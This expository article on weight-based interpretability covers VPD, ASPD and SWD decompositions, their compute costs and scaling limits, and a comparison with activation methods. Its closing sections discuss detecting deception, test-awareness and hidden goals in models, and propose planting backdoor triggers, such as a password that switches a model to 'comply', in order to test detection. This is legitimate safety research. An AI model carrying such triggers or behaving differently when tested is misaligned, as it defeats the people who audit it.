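Each column of *A* pairs with a row of *B* to make a rank-one unit, which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. An algorithm alternates between adjusting *A* and *B*, keeping only a fixed number of nonzero entries in each. SWD's description is simple in that each unit has few connections. Every unit runs on every token until researchers select a subset for a particular task, because SWD doesn't look for units that the model doesn't need on a given token.

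By a loose definition, the largest model decomposed so far is GPT-2 small, which has three times as many layers as the 67-million-parameter model and three times as many weights in the decomposed matrices. The work on larger models covers only one matrix out of hundreds. This can show whether a method finds sensible parts in that matrix, but not whether parts from different layers still work together.

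### What the small decomposition cost

VPD's training used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the 52 billion used to train the model. But VPD does much more computation on each token, so it took more than a quarter of the compute used to train the model.

The 38,912 subcomponents contain 121 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices they decompose. The importance predictor adds about 540 million weights. For every batch, VPD also runs the model several times with different masks.

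A rough estimate is possible from the usual rule that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two for the run itself and four for the gradients:

| Item | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Training the original model | 0.4 billion |
| Training VPD's predictor | 3.2 billion |
| VPD's random and adversarial runs | 4 to 4.5 billion |
| VPD in total | 7 to 8 billion |

VPD therefore needed nearly 20 times as much computation per token as the original training. It used a quarter as many tokens, so the whole decomposition took four to five times as much computation as training the model. This estimate ignores the computation used to compare positions in attention and any difference in hardware efficiency, so it could easily be off by a factor of two. Even so, the predictor alone probably took more computation than training the model did.

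A decomposition that costs several times as much as the original training run is practical for a small model, but developers would be unlikely to accept that cost for the largest models.

### Which costs grow

Some of these requirements grow predictably with model size. A larger model takes proportionally more computation per run, and VPD needs several runs per batch. If the ratio of subcomponent parameters to model weights stayed the same, the subcomponents of a trillion-parameter model would contain over four trillion numbers.

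The adversarial search also has to store a value for every subcomponent at every token in the batch. That came to about 1.3 billion values for the small model. With the 442,368 parts that Cao and colleagues used for GPT-2 small, the same batch would need 14.5 billion.

It is harder to say how large the predictor would need to be for a larger model. It was eight times the size of the model, but nobody has shown that it has to be. Its input and output steps must grow, since it reads the inputs to every matrix and returns a number for every subcomponent. With 442,368 subcomponents, the output step alone would need about 900 million weights at the present width. Separate predictors for separate layers would be smaller, but each would receive inputs from less of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues call their present design relatively simple and suspect that a more sophisticated one would predict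 importance better, but they don't say whether it would need less compute.

The number of tokens needed for the decomposition matters most, and it is unknown. Suppose a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and VPD takes 20 times as much computation per token as the training did. If 13 billion tokens were still enough, VPD would take less than 2 percent of the computation used for the original training. If it still needed a quarter of the training tokens, it would again take about five times as much computation as the original training.

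VPD can separate a mechanism from the others only if its data includes text on which the model uses that mechanism, and larger models presumably have more mechanisms that they rarely use. Many of the largest models also use only some of their experts on each token. An expert used on one token in fifty would be active on only 260 million of the 13 billion tokens.

The other methods need much less compute. Cao and colleagues trained ASPD on all of GPT-2 small with 2 billion tokens and four GPUs. Yan and colleagues used 4 million tokens to factorize the same model and 16 million more to fine-tune the result. SWD needs little compute partly because it leaves out the two compute-heavy parts of VPD, the predictor and the search for damaging removals. A decomposition without them may still be useful, but it gives no evidence that the rest of the model is irrelevant to a prediction.

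### Deeper networks

Running VPD on a larger model wouldn't guarantee a good decomposition. The decomposition of the four-layer model already fails under a long adversarial search, and greater depth creates further difficulties.

Cao and colleagues argue that VPD's training signal is too indirect in deep models. Yan and colleagues found some support for this when they applied VPD to one matrix of GPT-2 small. In its original form, VPD improved slowly, levelled off, and never came close enough to the original model's loss to be included in their main comparison, but a version trained to match the matrix's own output came close enough to be included.

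Both teams were promoting rival methods. Cao and colleagues used the same VPD loss coefficients on all three of their models instead of tuning them for each one. They did try adjusting the sparsity penalty automatically, but it didn't help.

Their appendix also has a result that is kinder to VPD. They repeated the intruder test while ignoring importances below 0.1, as VPD's developers do. Guessing gives 20 percent:

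| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 53% | 22% | 26% |
| VPD with a loss on the matrix's own output | 41% | 38% | 34% |
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |

With both changes, VPD does clearly better than guessing on the larger models, so its parts there aren't necessarily meaningless. They are still far less recognisable than ASPD's.

A local loss doesn't measure errors that build up from layer to layer. When Yan and colleagues replaced all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once, the model's loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44, which raises the typical probability of the correct next token from 2.0 to 3.2 percent. But the fine-tuned entries were no longer chosen to match the original matrices, so they might now compensate for one another's errors, as jointly trained transcoders do. In that case, the result would describe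 a slightly different model.

Closeness to the original weights also doesn't guarantee that a factorization preserves the model's predictions. Yan and colleagues factorized one matrix in two ways, with three quarters of the entries removed. The version that used only the weights had a relative error of 0.366, while the version that used a sample of activations had a larger error of 0.415. Under heavy pruning, however, the activation-based approach preserved the model's predictions better because it was more accurate in the directions that the model uses.

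A method for deep models will probably need both kinds of loss, a local one so that each matrix gets a clear signal and a global one so that errors don't accumulate. Adding a local loss to VPD is a first attempt at this, but only on single matrices. Cao and colleagues also give settings for a VPD predictor covering all of GPT-2 small. Their main text reports no results from it, though these would be more informative than another single-matrix test.

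### Making sense of the output

A faithful decomposition of a trillion-parameter model would have tens of millions of alive subcomponents if its ratio of stored numbers to weights matched the small model's. A language model could label each one, at some expense, but the labels wouldn't explain how the parts work together. In the small model, the adversarially pruned graph for one pronoun has 150 subcomponents, and the published explanation covers only the main routes through it.

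With 32 parts per matrix, ASPD has 2,304 parts active at each token in GPT-2 small, compared with 205 for VPD on the smaller model. Cao and colleagues used the ASPD parts to study how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had already identified the attention heads that do this. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others direct attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name.

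ASPD found parts that fit this account. One part in layer 3 responds to repeated names, and one in layer 5 belongs to an induction mechanism. Both feed a head in layer 8 that helps suppress "John". Removing a query part and a key part from that head eliminated much of its attention to the repeated name.

This is good evidence that the parts correspond to something real, and the training made no use of the known answer. But the researchers knew which heads to look at. Even so, they only partly understood several parts, and although they had hoped to find one specific to "John", they found one that responded to any token following a name. Interpreting a behaviour that nobody has studied would be harder.

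Bushnaq and colleagues hope to automate this work. Language models are improving at such tasks, as GPT-6 Astra's reading of small networks suggests. Checking the explanations would then be difficult, since nobody could read millions of them. One check is to predict the effect of an edit before making it, as the team did with emoticons. A program could run thousands of such tests and report how often the predictions were right.

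### "More-or-less ready"

In a May 2026 forum post, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), VPD's developers described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". Their paper is more cautious, calling the 67-million-parameter model "still a small model" and saying that scaling up will take engineering work and may also require a better adversarial search and a better predictor.

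The two statements are compatible if "ready" means that a larger run is worth attempting. No basic obstacle prevents one, since the subcomponents are compact and the method works on any matrix. But the claim is much too strong if it means that someone could apply VPD to a large model today and trust the result. Published tests by other groups suggest that they could not, even allowing for poor tuning.

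The paper suggests some ways to get useful results without decomposing everything, such as decomposing a model only with respect to a chosen set of texts. An auditor interested in how a model writes insecure code would look for the parts used on code and ignore those for poetry. This could save a lot of computation, but the parts may have other uses that the chosen texts don't reveal. Vigouroux and Sharkey's test on two lines of Python showed that this can be a serious problem. Any practical version would have to include ordinary text, at least to check for side effects.

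Another is to decompose only the difference between a model before and after fine-tuning:

*D* = *W*(after) − *W*(before)

Decomposing the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights is attractive for safety work, because developers use fine-tuning to shape how a model behaves towards people, and a harmful behaviour may enter at that stage. The change might also involve far fewer mechanisms than the whole model. Cao and colleagues suggest a similar use for ASPD. Neither team has yet published such a decomposition.

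The difference wouldn't explain everything, though. Suppose fine-tuning adds one part that detects a password and writes a direction meaning "comply". Decomposing *D* could reveal that part, but how the direction affects the model's behavior depends on the original weights, which *D* doesn't contain. An auditor would still need another method to trace that effect.

Bushnaq and colleagues also propose using an existing decomposition to interpret training. Each training step moves the weights in some direction, and one could describe that direction as strengthening some parts, weakening others and adding something new. A step that mostly strengthened parts for flattery would be a useful warning. This requires a good decomposition of the whole model first, so it doesn't reduce the work of decomposing the model, but it would make that work more worthwhile.

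### What activation methods have reached

Researchers who study activations already work on much larger models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) of Anthropic drew attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million entries. In one case, the model was writing a rhyming couplet, and entries for possible last words such as "rabbit" were active before it began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a line that ended in a different word. Decomposing the weights of the 67-million-parameter model has not produced a finding as interesting as this.

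The researchers said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, reported that the model's outputs stayed the same in about half of cases when the transcoder replaced the MLP layers. The graphs also took the attention patterns from the original model without explaining why the heads attended where they did.

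Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, is the broadest public set of such tools. It provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The tools contain more than a trillion trained parameters in total. Activation methods therefore also require a lot of compute, although researchers can train the tools for each layer separately.

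A dictionary for every layer can still miss what matters. Earlier in 2025, the same company's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests with autoencoder entries. Simple classifiers trained directly on the activations did better, especially on kinds of request that weren't in the training data. The team then made autoencoders a lower priority.

These results leave open most of the questions that parameter decomposition is meant to answer. An active entry for "rabbit" shows that the model represents the word in advance, but not which weights are responsible for choosing it or what else those weights do. Lindsey and colleagues partly checked their graphs by changing activations in the real model. This can confirm individual steps, but it doesn't show which weights implement them.

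Still, if someone needs to know something about a large model now, a partial answer about that model is usually more useful than a fuller one about a tiny model.

### What a tiny model can't show

Much of the interest in interpretability comes from concern about deception, hidden goals and long-term plans in models. The 67-million-parameter model is of little use for studying these.

The small model was trained only to predict text, so it has had no practice acting as an assistant or completing tasks. It can process at most 512 tokens at a time, about a page of text. To deceive someone on purpose, a model must track what is true and what the other person believes, and choose words that keep that belief false. The small model can continue a story in which a character lies, but there is no reason to think it can do any of this on its own account. It also can't recognise that it is being tested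 and behave differently, or carry out a plan in hundreds of steps.

It isn't known whether the mechanisms behind such behaviour would be easy to decompose, and studying how models handle pronouns and brackets can't settle the question. A disposition to deceive might depend on a few rarely used parts, which is the case VPD handles best. It might instead be spread over parts that the model also uses for ordinary things, such as predicting what a person will say next, and removing those would damage much else.

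Some related tests can be run on small models. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute planted hidden triggers in language models with 190 million weights, about three times as many as the 67-million-parameter model that VPD has decomposed. Someone could plant a trigger in the smaller model, decompose it, and ask people who don't know the trigger to find it. If they couldn't, there would be little reason to expect success with a large model.

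Such a test would have limits too, because a planted trigger may be simpler than anything that arises in normal training. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models separate human concepts more cleanly, which would make some of this work easier in larger models. But the company studied its own models, which it builds to be interpretable, so the finding may not apply to ordinary ones.

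### Is full reverse engineering the right goal?

The most ambitious hope for parameter decomposition is an account of everything a model does. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an introductory forum post, compares this to an exploded view of an engine, which shows every part and how the parts fit together. Such an account would let people trace information through the network and predict its behaviour precisely.

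The main argument for trying to explain nearly all of a model is that dangerous behaviour may be rare. A model that behaves well in a million tests could behave badly in a situation nobody thought to test. Finding a mechanism for honest behaviour doesn't rule out another for dishonest behaviour elsewhere in the model. Only a nearly complete account would justify claiming that there is nothing else to find. VPD at least measures what is missing, because the parts and the remainder must add up to the whole model.

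A small remainder, or even a complete list of parts, doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. The labels can still be wrong, and the parts can interact in ways that nobody has worked out. The small model's loss also rises by 0.23 when only the important parts run, which is enough that the parts left out could easily include a rare dangerous behaviour.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It now prefers to start from a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method first and measure progress on a task with a clear result. This is a reasonable response to cases like the one with harmful requests, where a simple classifier outperformed an elaborate tool. Research pursued only for understanding can go wrong for years without anyone noticing if no practical outcome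 depends on its findings.

The pragmatic approach also has a drawback. A classifier for deception needs examples of deception, and it may fail on deception unlike those examples. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published within days of DeepMind's post. If a method for understanding networks worked in general, people could apply it to problems they hadn't anticipated.

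The disagreement is partly about how soon answers are needed. Full reverse engineering is a poor choice for someone who expects to need answers about the largest models within a few years, since the method has covered only 28 million weights so far and most of what they do is still unexplained. The case for it is better when the research can wait, particularly because each step can be tested. A modest next step would be to decompose all of GPT-2 small with VPD and compare its robustness with that of the four-layer model. This would show whether tripling the depth makes the parts much less faithful, and an academic group could probably afford it.
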